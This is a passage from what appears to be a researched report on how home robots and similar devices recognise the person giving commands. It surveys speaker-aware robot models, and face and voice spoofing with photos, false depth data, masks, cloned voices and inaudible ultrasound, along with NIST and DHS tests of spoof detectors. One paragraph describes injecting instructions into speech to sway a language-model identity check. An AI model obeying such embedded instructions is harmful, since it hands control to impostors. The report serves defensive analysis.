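Updating can also make a robot forget earlier views of its target. In one recording, the best system had seen the target from the front, then followed them from behind for a long time, and failed to recognise them when they next faced the camera. Ye and colleagues suggest deliberately keeping varied older images in memory. It would also make sense for a household robot to keep the original enrolment picture unchanged and check the person against it before any sensitive action. The robot might still follow a guest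 by mistake, but this check would prevent it from unlocking a safe for them.

### VLAS and the owner of the cup

Unlike a face or a jumper, a voice arrives together with the order, so the robot doesn't have to work out which of the people it can see was speaking. Many robots lose this advantage because they convert speech to text before passing it to their model. The model then receives "Please pick up my cup" with no sign of whose cup it is.

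*VLAS* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents a robot model that takes in spoken orders directly as audio. A separate module extracts a voiceprint, a numerical description of the speaker's voice, and uses it to look up that person's record in a database. The record might include which cup is theirs or how they like something done. The model uses this information, the spoken order and the camera images to produce the arm's movements.

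In simulated tests with synthetic voices it had not heard in training, VLAS completed 86.5% of tasks that depended on knowing the speaker. With recordings of real people, it completed 78.6%. Success fell more on tasks about preferences (from 84.6% to 70.0%) than on tasks about who owned an object (from 94.7% to 89.5%). Zhao and colleagues also showed the system using a real robot arm to pick out the right person's cup.

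Nearly all of the benefit came from the database. Without the lookup, VLAS scored 16.0%. A comparison model given written commands and the retrieved information scored 82.0%, so using spoken commands directly added only a little.

This makes the lookup the critical step. If the software mistakes the guest's voice for the homeowner's, the robot will fetch the wrong cup even if it does everything else correctly. If the request is "bring me my tablets", the same error could be dangerous. A mistake can also persist. *COOL* (2026) describes a robot that learns who owns which objects, and includes a simulated fault in which the robot consistently swaps people's identities. Such a robot could answer questions about ownership consistently while attributing everybody's belongings to the wrong people.

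### RoboOmni and overheard conversation

VLAS waits for an order and then works out who gave it, but the robot model *RoboOmni* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) doesn't need an order. It infers what somebody would like it to do from conversation, other sounds in the room and what it sees. In one example, the robot hears a juicer and gathers from a conversation that a man called John finds the homemade juice too sour. It sees a refrigerator, concludes that he would prefer cola, and offers to get him some.

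RoboOmni learned from about 141,000 examples. To make them, the researchers had a language model rewrite simple robot commands as household conversations, then turned these into audio with more than 5,000 synthetic voices. In simulation, RoboOmni carried out 85.6% of tasks based on such conversations. The best of the other robot models, which were designed for explicit written commands, managed 25.9%. When real people gave direct spoken orders, RoboOmni did only slightly better than the best alternative, succeeding 76.6% of the time compared with 73.8%.

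Every conversation was developed from a single command, so each has one correct answer about whose wishes to follow, which RoboOmni must recover. Some examples do require the robot to choose between people using what Wang and colleagues call "identity cues", characteristics such as age and gender that the model can detect in a voice. RoboOmni did about as well on these examples as on the others.

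But the training voices fall into six groups: male or female, and elderly, adult or child. A homeowner and her guest who are both adult women belong to the same group. Even when the robot correctly classifies a speaker as a child, that doesn't show whether the child lives there or what the parents allow. A robot that acts on overheard remarks also lets people who never meant to instruct it, and perhaps voices on the television, influence what it does.

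RoboOmni's main safeguard is to ask before acting. In the researchers' examples, it asks things like "Would you like me to…?" and waits for an answer. This should prevent many misunderstandings, but anyone in the room can say yes. If the guest remarks that it would be nice to see the study and then accepts the robot's offer to open it, asking hasn't solved the original problem. The robot would also have to check who answered and whether that person may open the study.

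### Mía and the first person to speak

Mía is a robotic rabbit weighing about three kilos, built at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid (UC3M) as a companion for older people. It has a microphone but no camera, and recognises people by their voices. According to UC3M's *Robotic pet rabbit created that recognizes who hugs it by their voice* (2026), the university is testing it in Madrid day centres with people who have cognitive decline. Mía is meant to adapt to each person, for instance by calming someone who tends to be restless. It needs no set-up phase, and the voiceprints stay on the robot.

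*A User Recognition Methodology Based on Voice Biometrics and Dynamic Clustering* (Segura-Bencomo, Maroto-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) explains how Mía learns a voice. The software turns each utterance that is long enough into a list of 128 numbers and checks whether it fits a group of similar utterances from someone who already has a profile. If it doesn't, the software sets it aside. Once three of these utterances form a new group, the software creates a profile with a random code instead of a name.

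The researchers tested the robot Mía with ten people, who each read aloud to it alone for three or four minutes. Five of them had recorded their voices beforehand, and Mía recognised them in 73% of their 116 utterances. The other five were new, and Mía correctly assigned 71% of their 107 utterances to a new profile. It identified no one in most of the remaining utterances. It mistook a speaker for a different known person only once in the 223 utterances. This count may be slightly too low, because the software sometimes puts two people into one group when it loads its database, and the researchers counted a result as correct if it matched that group.

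Splitting one person into two profiles was more common. Mía recognised one man twice, then classified him as a new person and assigned his next 16 identified utterances to the new profile. One of the newcomers also ended up with two profiles. A pet robot that makes this error loses its record of what someone likes, and Segura-Bencomo and colleagues suggest deleting profiles that have gone unused for some time. On a robot that controlled the front door, doing so could delete the homeowner's profile.

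Mía treats anyone who talks to it for long enough as someone it should serve. Nobody vouches for a new speaker, and the profile doesn't record whether the voice belongs to a resident, a nurse or a visitor. This is reasonable in a day centre, where Mía doesn't control any doors and everyone is welcome to stroke it. The same method would cause problems if a manufacturer used it to choose an owner, because the first voice a new robot hears might be that of the courier or the installer. Security engineers call this approach "trust on first use", and it works only if the intended owner is the first to speak to the robot.

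Mía also keeps the last person it recognised as its current user until it recognises someone else or shuts down. It doesn't try to recognise speakers from utterances of fewer than ten words, because short ones gave unreliable voiceprints. If a household robot worked this way, a stranger could give a three-word order such as "Open the door" straight after the homeowner had spoken, and the robot would still treat the homeowner as its current user.

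### Personal service and permission

Assuming that the last user is still there, as Mía does, is sensible for personal service, where a wrong guess does little harm. If a robot's software gives a voice a score of 0.6 for the homeowner and 0.5 for the guest, the robot may as well play the homeowner's favourite music. Before unlocking a door, it should check whether 0.6 is high enough, regardless of which score is higher. If it isn't, the robot should treat the speaker as a bystander until they prove who they are in another way.

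Such caution has serious drawbacks with present technology, as the 16.3% result on TPT-Bench shows, so it makes sense to reserve it for orders that could do harm. For those orders, a robot may need stronger evidence than appearance alone, such as a PIN, a phone, or a combination of cues that includes the way someone walks, which some prototypes use.

Roboticists have also used voice recognition to decide who may control a robot. Segura-Bencomo and colleagues describe earlier work on Maggie, a social robot that refused control to unknown speakers, and on a humanoid that accepted commands only from people it recognised. The Maggie study concentrated on how to build the system and gave no standard measures of accuracy, so an owner can't tell how often the robot would give the wrong person control.

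Personal service can also need strict identity checks when it involves private information. If a record like those VLAS retrieves listed where the homeowner keeps her passport, even the question "where did I leave my passport?" would need the same check as an order to open the door.

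## Laboratory attacks with false faces, voices and gestures

The experiments on following people and serving them personally did not include impostors. Researchers have mostly tested impostors on phones, door-entry devices and smart speakers. Robots use similar cameras and microphones, so they probably share many of the same weaknesses. But attacks and defences can work differently at longer range. A phone usually checks a face at arm's length, while a household robot may have to recognise the homeowner from across the kitchen with the television on.

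*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a 2025 paper by Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, reviews the security of humanoid robots and is unrelated to the smart-home review of the same name. It sorts 39 known attacks and 35 defences into seven layers of a robot, from its motors and frame up to the "social interface" people use to deal with it. The security of this interface was the least developed area in the 89 studies selected for the review. Researchers have shown ways to attack it, including commands that people cannot hear and attacks on depth-based face authentication, but tested defences are scarce. Some attacks on lower layers, such as false readings for the laser sensors used in navigation, already have specific countermeasures. A humanoid could therefore be better defended against false laser readings than against someone posing as its owner.

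The review also gives three real robots, Pepper, G1 EDU and Digit, security maturity scores of between 39.9% and 79.5%. The scores estimate how well each robot's defences cover the catalogue of attacks, not how often an attack would succeed.

### Photographs, light and depth

A face and a good photograph of it can be hard to tell apart with an ordinary camera, because both can produce the same image. One early remedy was to change the light, since a nose and a cheek face in different directions and reflect a flash differently, whereas a flat sheet reflects it more evenly. *Liveness Detection Using Implicit 3D Features*, a 2018 paper, showed that an extra light source or a second camera could reduce spoofing in this way.

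*Aurora Guard* (2019) developed the idea into a light challenge, in which the system casts light on the face and checks the reflection. With an ordinary colour camera, the system performed about as well as a depth camera against the flat fakes that were hardest to detect. If the light changes unpredictably, a video recorded earlier will show the wrong reflections.

A light challenge would be harder to use on a robot. Light from a small lamp weakens with the square of the distance, so a face two metres away receives about a twenty-fifth of the light it would receive at 40 centimetres. In a sunny kitchen, the reflection could be too faint to measure. Aurora Guard's developers also designed it to detect flat fakes, whereas a mask is three-dimensional, like a real face.

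Many face authentication systems now use depth cameras. A common type projects a fixed pattern of infrared dots and calculates the shape of a face from how far each dot appears to shift. This stops an attacker who only holds up a photograph. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *DepthFake* that an attacker could give the camera false depth information to go with the photograph. The attacker needed one picture of the victim, access to a depth camera of the same model, and a chance to set up equipment near the target device.

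The researchers tested face authentication software from three companies, connected to a commercial depth camera. When the software checked depth alone, the attack succeeded 79.4% of the time. When it also checked the colour image for signs of a fake, the success rate fell to either 59.4% or 57.4%. The paper gives both figures, but the results for the three products support the lower one. The combined attack worked only if the software revealed its confidence score, which many products would not do.

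These percentages are shares of video frames (1,000 for each of 50 people), not of separate attempts to get in. A system that required many passing frames in a row would be harder to fool, though perhaps not by much. On a commercial door-entry device, 61.2% of frames passed, including runs of more than six in a row. In a test with ten volunteers, every photograph that passed the liveness check also matched the victim's face, so the share of attacks that got through the whole system (IAPAR) was the same as the share that fooled the liveness check (APCER).

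Room lighting made little difference to the depth-only attack, but badly positioned equipment cut its success rate to about 30%. The need for careful positioning makes the attack awkward to carry out at someone's front door, and even more awkward against a robot that moves around.

Wu and colleagues recommend that the camera randomise its dot pattern as a defence. An attacker would then have to learn the current pattern and produce matching false depth before the pattern changed. This should make the attack much harder, but they did not test the defence. Randomising the pattern also wouldn't help against a mask, which gives a true depth reading.

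### Lifelike masks

Later work suggests that masks are a serious problem for consumer devices. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *UiAs*, enrolled a person on commercial phones and tablets, then had somebody else wear a custom mask of that person's face. The devices accepted the wearer in 64.17% of attempts on average, with rates ranging from 36.67% on one make of phone to 83.33% on another. None of the devices accepted flat fakes.

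An attack counted as a success if the device accepted the wearer as the enrolled person, so these figures estimate IAPAR. The researchers made only 30 attempts on each device, but even the best result is too far above NIST's recommended limit of 7% to be explained by chance. But each custom mask cost about $2,000 and required pictures of the victim from several angles. A weekend guest is unlikely to go to that trouble to get into the study, though a burglar after a valuable painting might.

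Chen and colleagues also built a defence that sends radio waves and high-pitched sound towards the face and measures the reflections. Living skin reflects both differently from a mask. The difficulty is that the shape of the face affects the reflections much more than the material does, so a detector trained on some people's faces tends to fail on others. Their solution relies on the two sensors sitting side by side and therefore picking up nearly the same shape. In simplified form:

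radio reading = shape + radio response of the material

sound reading = shape + sound response of the material

radio reading − sound reading = difference between the two material responses

Suppose the homeowner's face shape contributes 90 units to each reading, while her skin adds 5 to the radio reading and 2 to the sound reading. Subtracting the sound reading from the radio reading gives 3. If the guest's face shape contributes 70 units and the skin adds the same amounts, the result is still 3. A mask material that adds 1 to the radio reading and 4 to the sound reading would give −3 with either face shape. Real readings are on different scales, so the software first has to learn how to align them.

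With 14 participants, the system was 93.25% accurate on people it had not seen in training. It accepted 4.8% of mask presentations and rejected 8.7% of real faces. Without the subtraction, accuracy fell to 53.25%, little better than guessing. A detector that used only camera images accepted 99% of the masks.

The main test used a single custom mask, a copy of one researcher's face, so it gives limited evidence about masks of other people. Accuracy stayed above 92% in a separate test on masks made of unfamiliar materials. Distance is a bigger obstacle for robots, because participants faced the sensors from about 20 centimetres away and the researchers tested only distances between 15 and 25 centimetres. Accuracy stayed above 91% over that range and was at least 88% when people turned their heads by up to 35 degrees. Background music and nearby speech had little effect.

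A robot could ask the homeowner to come close before it unlocked a safe, but it couldn't check her this way from across a room. At the reported error rate, it would turn her away about four times in every 50 requests. She would also have to stand apart from other people, because Chen and colleagues designed the system for one person at a time and expect reflections from several people to overlap.

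### Recordings, cloned voices and commands people cannot hear

A voice authentication system that only compares voiceprints will accept a good enough recording. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) dates the first documented attack of this kind to the 1990s. Attackers could then play back only words the victim had been recorded saying. Voice cloning let them make the victim's voice say anything, and by the early 2020s the amount of recorded speech needed to clone a voice had dropped from hours to seconds.

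An attacker might not need a recording of the victim's voice. In *Can I Hear Your Face?*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) generated a synthetic voice from one image of the victim's face. They tested it on eight voice authentication systems, including services from WeChat and Microsoft, and the attack worked at least some of the time on each.

The work of Jiang and colleagues suggests that one photograph can help to produce both a false face and a false voice. If so, a face check and a voice check used together are less independent than they seem. A PIN or a phone would add more protection.

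Small changes to a recording can also make the software identify the wrong speaker, even though people barely notice them. Kamel and colleagues found that these changes work well when the attacker has full access to the model, but often fail once a loudspeaker plays the audio into a room. Cloned voices work without access to the model and regularly fool software and human listeners. Since a robot normally hears people through the air, cloned voices and plain recordings are probably the more practical threat.

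Newer systems that use language models to judge who is speaking may have another weakness. Kamel and colleagues warn that an attacker could include instructions to the model in the speech meant to prove their identity, which could influence whether the system accepts the claim. Researchers have only begun to study this.

Ultrasound can produce a signal resembling ordinary speech in some microphones, so a device can receive a command that the people in the room cannot hear. Other attacks hide a command in noise or music. The attacker needs a suitable sound source within range of the device, and also needs the victim's voice if the device checks who is speaking. A homeowner may hear a guest play a recording of her saying "open the door" and object, but she has no chance to object to an inaudible command.

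A defence against ultrasonic attacks may not work against recordings, and vice versa. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that the EarArray detector was built to detect ultrasonic attacks, not false speech at normal voice frequencies. The paper's own system, ArrayID, deals mainly with recordings.

### ArrayID on a smart speaker

ArrayID is designed to tell whether a command came from a human mouth or a loudspeaker. It uses only the ring of microphones that many smart speakers already have, so nobody has to carry a device or perform a gesture. The researchers assume the attacker has recordings of the victim and controls a device in the house that can play them, such as a smart TV.

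ArrayID dates from 2022, and other researchers have since applied a similar comparison between microphones to smart glasses.

The method relies on the small differences between what each microphone picks up. In the researchers' simplified model, sound fades steadily as it travels, and the logarithm of its strength at a microphone falls in proportion to the distance from the speaker. Overall loudness raises every microphone's reading by the same amount, so it has no effect on how much the readings vary. That leaves:

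spread of the log readings = rate of fading × spread of the distances

The rate at which sound fades depends on its frequencies, which differ between a mouth and a loudspeaker. This difference is useful only if the spread of the distances from the source to the microphones stays the same when someone walks around the room. It nearly does in a ring of four or more evenly spaced microphones. If the source is much farther away than the ring's radius *r*, the standard deviation of the distances is about *r*/√2 in every direction, or about 3.5 centimetres for a ring with a 5-centimetre radius.

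With only two microphones 10 centimetres apart, the same quantity ranges from zero, when the person is equally far from both, to 5 centimetres, when the person is in line with them. This helps explain why an earlier two-microphone method worked only when people held the device in a fixed position. On the ArrayID recordings, that method was 77.99% accurate.

The researchers recorded 20 people giving commands and replayed the recordings through 14 devices. They used development boards with six or eight microphones in place of commercial smart speakers, which don't readily give users access to the raw audio. ArrayID wrongly accepted 13 of 22,539 replayed commands and wrongly rejected 40 of 10,241 genuine ones. Its accuracy varied with the conditions:

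| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same people and playback devices as in training | 99.84% |
| Trained at one distance and tested at others, from 1.2 to 2.4 metres | Above 99.4% |
| A different room | 99.30% |
| Speaker walking | 98.2% |
| Background noise of 45 decibels | 98.8% |
| Background noise of 65 decibels | 86.3% |
| People not included in training | 92.97% |

Noise therefore mattered much more than distance or movement, which made little difference. Sixty-five decibels is roughly as loud as a lively conversation, which is common in a family kitchen. A robot would also add the noise of its own motors, which would be much closer to the microphones than the homeowner's mouth.

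New people were another weak point. The average of 92.97% includes one person for whom accuracy was only 74.53%. A manufacturer could reduce the problem by having each resident record some commands during setup. In another test, recording about 51 commands per person took under three minutes and was enough for 99.14% accuracy. But a visitor who is allowed to ask for a glass of water will not have recorded any commands, so the robot may mistake the visitor for a recording.

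Meng and colleagues suggest updating the system automatically from everyday commands to keep up with changes in how people speak. They acknowledge that an attacker could exploit this by feeding it misleading examples. The person-following robots that keep updating their picture of a target have a similar weakness, though their misleading examples are accidental.

ArrayID also did well against some more sophisticated attacks. It caught all 100 attempts with each of two methods that tamper with audio to mislead speech or speaker recognition. When the attacker altered a recording to resemble live speech, its accuracy ranged from 92.74% to 100%, depending on the playback device. The reported tests did not include ultrasound.

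Even a perfect version would establish only that a living person had spoken. The stranger at the intercom is a living person too, although ArrayID might reject his voice because it comes through a loudspeaker. It might reject the homeowner for the same reason if she called the robot from work through a speakerphone.

### AuthGlass and the position of the wearer

Smart glasses have an advantage over a smart speaker because their wearer's mouth is always in nearly the same place relative to the frame. *AuthGlass* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses this for a liveness check. The prototype glasses had 14 ordinary microphones along the frame and two in the nose pads that picked up vibrations through the wearer's head. The check compares a voice's loudness and arrival time at different points on the frame. A voice from across the room produces a different pattern from the wearer's own, so the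 check should reject bystanders as well as recordings.

The researchers recorded 42 people saying 15 short phrases in a quiet conference room, then tested two kinds of replay. In the first, a loudspeaker played the phrases from 25 centimetres to one metre away. In the second, a mannequin with a speaker in its mouth wore the glasses, imitating how sound travels from a wearer's mouth around the head. An attacker would need recordings of the owner for both, and the glasses and a fairly elaborate dummy for the second.

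The check was more than 96% accurate against the loudspeaker but only 76% accurate against the mannequin. When the researchers used a selected set of microphones, accuracy against the mannequin also rose above 96%. They chose that set by comparing how different combinations performed on the attacks they had recorded, so accuracy may be somewhat lower against a new kind of dummy.

The researchers also simulated the microphone layouts of two commercial products, Ray-Ban Meta and Rokid glasses, by using only the prototype microphones in similar positions. They did not test the products themselves. Accuracy against the mannequin fell to about 50% with both layouts, which is no better than chance because the test contained equal numbers of genuine and false commands. The Rokid layout did equally badly against a loudspeaker 25 centimetres in front of the face, but the Ray-Ban layout still worked.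 The researchers attribute the failures to the symmetrical placement of the microphones, because a sound from straight ahead reaches both sides of the frame at the same time and gives the software little information.

The method has the advantage of learning only from genuine speech. Several competing detectors scored well on the attacks they had trained on but much worse on new ones. One fell from about 90% to 75%, and another was no better than chance. Xu and colleagues think these detectors had learned to recognise particular loudspeakers. This is a good reason to distrust high accuracy figures when training and testing use the same playback equipment, as they did for ArrayID's main result.

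Participants sat still in a quiet room, so the main experiments don't show how walking or street noise would affect the glasses. The approach also doesn't transfer directly to a household robot, because the user doesn't wear the robot. A robot could still use the direction of a voice to work out which of the people it can see was speaking. That would help when it recognises the homeowner's face but the guest beside her gives the order.

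In *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey that includes cloned voices impersonating authorised operators, Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026) argue that a deepfake detector should not make the final decision by itself when a machine controls physical equipment. One reason they give is that detection can take too long. A safety device in a power grid may have to act within 4 milliseconds, while one method of checking whether audio is authentic needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal. A household robot could wait that long before opening a safe, but not before obeying a shout of "stop". Hatami and colleagues recommend also checking where information came from and whether it is physically plausible. A robot that hears the homeowner's voice might, for example, check whether her phone is in the house.

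### Gestures and authority

Developers train a gesture recogniser to ignore differences between people so that it gives the same answer whoever makes the gesture. If it works perfectly, a beckoning wave from the homeowner or a stranger produces the result "come here", with no indication of who waved. An attacker only needs to have seen the gesture once, and doesn't need a photograph, a recording or a mask. A person on television might even trigger the robot by accident.

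A person's voice and walk give a robot some evidence of who they are, but a raised palm probably gives it much less.

Driverless cars have to deal with gestures from strangers who may have real authority. A police officer can wave a car through a red light, so the car needs to recognise that the person is an officer, even if it doesn't know the officer's name. Human drivers judge authority from uniforms, flashing lights, barricades and the general scene. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a review of how driverless cars handle such situations, found that current cars struggle both to recognise authority and to interpret instructions. It cites a car that drove away from police officers during a stop.

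That is a failure to obey a genuine officer, and the review doesn't consider people who pretend to be one. Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment testing whether a driverless car obeys someone imitating an officer's signals. It is less clear whether anyone has tried this with robots or drones, so the case against relying on gestures rests on how recognisers work, not on a direct study of robots.

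The nearest experimental evidence comes from *CHAI* (2025), a study of attacks that use written text. It tested tracking software set to find a particular police department's patrol car. False police lettering on a civilian car led the software to misidentify the car as one of the department's. Anybody can also put on a uniform or a reflective jacket, so adding clothing recognition to gesture recognition would stop only an impostor who wasn't wearing one.

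A car that demands stronger proof may ignore a real officer at the scene of a crash. Cars usually stop when uncertain, but Tandon and colleagues describe cases where a stopped car was itself the hazard, including one that reportedly blocked an ambulance crew on its way to a shooting. Letting anyone stop a machine is therefore riskier on a road than in a living room. A remote operator could look through the car's cameras and decide whether the person is an officer, but this takes time that emergency crews may not have. An officer's radio or phone could instead send the car a digital credential, so the gesture would only need to show what the officer wants.

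A household robot can link a gesture to a person by working out whose arm moved and which identity it has assigned to that body. Any earlier tracking mistake then carries over to the gesture. People also combine gestures with speech, which creates a problem that face and voice checks would miss. If the homeowner says "throw that away" while looking at an empty box, and the guest points at the homeowner's folder of documents, the robot may correctly authenticate the homeowner's voice and still put the folder in the bin.

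## Independent tests of spoof detection

In the laboratory attacks, each team tried its own method on a few products it chose, so the results can't be used to compare detectors. A proper comparison requires a tester with no product to sell to run the same attacks against every detector. Government agencies and accredited laboratories do this for face-spoof detectors, mostly with phone selfies. No comparable test of a household robot appears to exist.

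### How testers keep a test fair

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the standard that defines APCER and BPCER, lets testers choose the attacks and the pass marks. Paravision, which sells face recognition software, makes this point about the two best-known kinds of test in its article *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta*. Two products can therefore both pass "in accordance with ISO/IEC 30107-3" after facing very different fakes.

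Good testers keep their attacks secret. A developer who knows which mask the tester will use can train the detector on that mask, and an attacker can then succeed with a different one. Developers can also train on public collections of images, which makes their detectors look better than they would be in use (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026, *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*). Testers therefore prefer sequestered images, which they keep on their own computers and never release.

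The tester also needs volunteers who present their real faces, because a detector that rejected every face would have a perfect APCER, and only tests on real people would show that it was useless. Somebody also has to fix the threshold in advance or apply one rule to every product. Otherwise each company could pick the threshold that suited the test.

Testers sort attacks by cost and complexity. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses three classes, A, B and C, with the cheapest fakes in Class A.

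Commercial certificates are less informative than comparative tests. iBeta, an accredited laboratory in Colorado, publishes lists of products that have passed at each of its levels. According to Paravision, a product must stop every attack to pass, but iBeta often allows it to reject up to 15% of genuine presentations, and the published lists don't give each product's actual rejection rate. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login technology, has its own requirements. The revision history of its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) records levels with limits of 15% and 7% on the share of attacks that get through the whole system.

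Some certificates cover hardware that a robot could use. iBeta's *RealSense PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2026) reports a week of tests on a camera module attached to a PC. This is closer to a robot's camera than a phone is, but the camera wasn't moving around a home as it would on a robot.

### NIST's test of 82 detectors

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) describes the largest public comparison of face spoof detectors. NIST tested 82 programs from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack attempts and 21,000 genuine presentations. The attacks were of nine types, and NIST didn't show developers the images or tell them which types it had chosen.

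All the detectors were passive, meaning they didn't ask the person to do anything, and used only software to judge an ordinary colour photograph or video. NIST tested them on two tasks: detecting attackers who were impersonating somebody else, and detecting attackers who were trying not to be recognised. The first is closer to the problem of someone pretending to be the homeowner.

NIST compared the detectors at two settings. One allowed each detector to reject 1% of genuine images and counted the attacks it missed. The other allowed it to miss 1% of attacks and counted the genuine images it rejected. These were the best results for impersonation with still images:

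| Attack | Attacks missed, with 1% of genuine images rejected | Genuine images rejected, with 1% of attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph on paper or a tablet | 0% | 0.01% |
| The same, with edges and hands out of view | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

No single program achieved all these figures, because different programs came first on different attacks. For example, the program that did best on silicone masks was not the best on type 4. Only a small share of the 82 programs did well on any type of attack.

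After the test, NIST named only the attacks that several developers could detect well, so the undisclosed types are mostly the harder ones. An attacker could still find these, because all of them were already public knowledge. In the second task, the best detector missed 62% of type 4 attacks when set to reject 1% of genuine images.

Masks vary in material and workmanship, which may explain why NIST's good result on silicone masks differs from the study by Chen, Lyu and colleagues, in which a camera-only detector accepted 99% of presentations of a custom mask. NIST also had only 207 images of silicone masks. Even if each image had been an independent attempt, a detector that caught them all could still have a true miss rate of about 1.4%.

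Two other findings could help a robot's designers. When Ngan and colleagues added the scores of four of the more accurate detectors, the combination beat the best single detector on every type of impersonation attack. Many detectors also made fewer errors with video than with a single image. The video tests included few attacks, but the result is encouraging because a robot usually sees a person for more than an instant.

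### The Department of Homeland Security's tests

NIST tested detectors on stored images. DHS ran a demonstration in 2024 at the Maryland Test Facility to see what happens when people use complete products, for example to open a bank account from home. It included 15 passive detectors and six active ones, which require the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head.

According to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, 661 volunteers took selfies for the test. They used the active products live, while the testers ran the passive ones on images they had already collected. DHS asked companies to aim for a BPCER of 1% and set a limit of 3% on both BPCER and APCER.

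None of the six active detectors met the BPCER limit. They rejected between 3.5% and 58.6% of genuine users. Nine of the 15 passive detectors met the limit. Results on attacks were better, and two active and two passive detectors caught every attack. DHS also counted each active detector separately on iPhones and Android phones. Ten of these 12 combinations met the limit for Class A attacks, but only six did for Classes B and C.

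Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that the median detector missed 2% of attacks made with screens and printouts, the cheapest kind, but one detector missed 88%. It also reports that active detectors rejected, on average, 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. A companion robot for elderly people might therefore reject its users more often than the overall average.

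Even a detector that stopped every attack could reject too many genuine users. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* describes one that met the limit on the rate of such rejections (BPCER) on two Android phones but exceeded it on an iPhone. The only other passive detector that stopped every attack exceeded the limit on all three phones.

DHS followed this with a "rally" in 2025 and published the results in 2026. This time there were six active and 12 passive detectors, and the BPCER limit was looser, at 5%. DHS set a threshold and a more demanding goal for each measure. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives these counts:

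| | Active (6) | Passive (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Met the BPCER threshold or goal | 2 | 8 |
| Met the APCER threshold or goal | 3 | 1 |
| Met every threshold | 1 | 1 |

Two of the 18 detectors passed overall. Most of the passive ones rarely rejected genuine users but let too many attacks through. The limits and the set of detectors tested changed between 2024 and 2025, so the pass counts can't show whether detectors improved.

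The passive detector that passed, from Paravision, had an APCER of 1.7% and a BPCER below 0.5%. The active one, from Idemia Public Security, had an APCER of 3.3% and a BPCER of 4.8%. Sources disagree about the other passive detectors. The main article counts three that met the BPCER goal, but Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* calls Paravision the only provider to do so, perhaps because the others had not identified themselves publicly.

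DHS gives each entrant an alias. Companies choose whether to reveal theirs and which numbers to advertise, so good results get more publicity. One entrant advertised its detector's perfect APCER, speed and user satisfaction in the headline of a press release, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026). The same detector rejected 6% of genuine users, too many to meet the BPCER threshold.

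An active check would be awkward for a robot that takes orders all day. Idemia's took 23 seconds on average, so 40 orders a day would require about 15 minutes of checks. A robot would probably need a passive detector for everyday orders and could reserve the active check for riskier ones, such as opening a safe.

Adding more checks can also lock out more genuine people. After the 2024 tests, DHS calculated how 3,024 combinations of products for spoof detection, face recognition and identity document checks would perform. SAIC, the contractor whose laboratory did the work, reports in *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) that the median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users. Fewer than 1% met the targets for both security and convenience. SAIC sells testing services, so it has an interest in such findings, but some loss is expected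 when checks are combined. If three independent checks each accept 90% of genuine people, only about 73% will pass all three.

A household robot wouldn't need to check a driving licence for every request, but it might check a face, a voice and a phone. If it required all three to match, the errors would add up in the same way.

### Low light and automatic capture

The 2024 demonstration tested passive detectors on well-lit pictures that staff had helped to take. Howard and colleagues tested passive detectors on pictures taken without those advantages. In September 2024, 634 paid volunteers took selfies with an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. The researchers then ran the pictures through nine commercial passive detectors, each from a different company.

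There were three scenarios:

- In office light (600 to 650 lux), a staff member guided the volunteer and checked the picture.
- In low light (0 to 20 lux), a staff member did the same.
- With automatic capture, an app gave instructions, checked the picture and took it without any help from staff. The room was as bright as in the office scenario, but the light was warmer and came more from the front.

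Everybody did the automatic scenario, and about half of the volunteers also did the other two. The companies had set their detectors to aim for a BPCER of 1%. If a detector gave no answer, that counted as rejecting the person. The researchers judged each detector by its worst result on the three phones and compared this with a limit of 3%:

| Detector | Office light | Automatic capture | Low light |
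|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| B | 44% | 24% | 31% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| D | 0% | 21% | 7% |
| E | 0% | 2% | 25% |
| F | 5% | 39% | 50% |
| G | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| H | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| I | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Number below 3% | 7 | 4 | 1 |

Only detector G kept its rejection rate below 3% throughout. Its 2% rate in low light comes from roughly 300 pictures, or about six rejections, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4%. Detector G was the most reliable at accepting real people, but the study presented no fakes to any of the detectors, so these results don't show how well it detects attacks.

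To estimate the effect on a typical detector, Howard and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between detectors and phones. Their abstract mentions error rates rising about fourfold in low light, but the model actually multiplies the odds of an error:

odds = error rate ÷ (1 − error rate)

The model gives an error rate of 1.4% for a typical detector in office light, or odds of 0.0142. Low light multiplies those odds by 4.06, to 0.0576, which is an error rate of 5.4%. Automatic capture roughly doubles the office-light odds, raising the error rate to 2.8%.

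At such low rates, odds and rates are almost the same, so the error rate also rises nearly fourfold. The difference matters more when the error rate is already high. According to the model, a detector that already rejected 20% of people would reject about 50% in low light, not 80%.

The model also applies the same multiplier to every detector, which fits some of them poorly. Detector C's error rate rose from 0% in office light to 66% in low light on the iPhone, while detector B's worst result improved. The fourfold figure is an average effect, so a manufacturer would still have to test its chosen detector.

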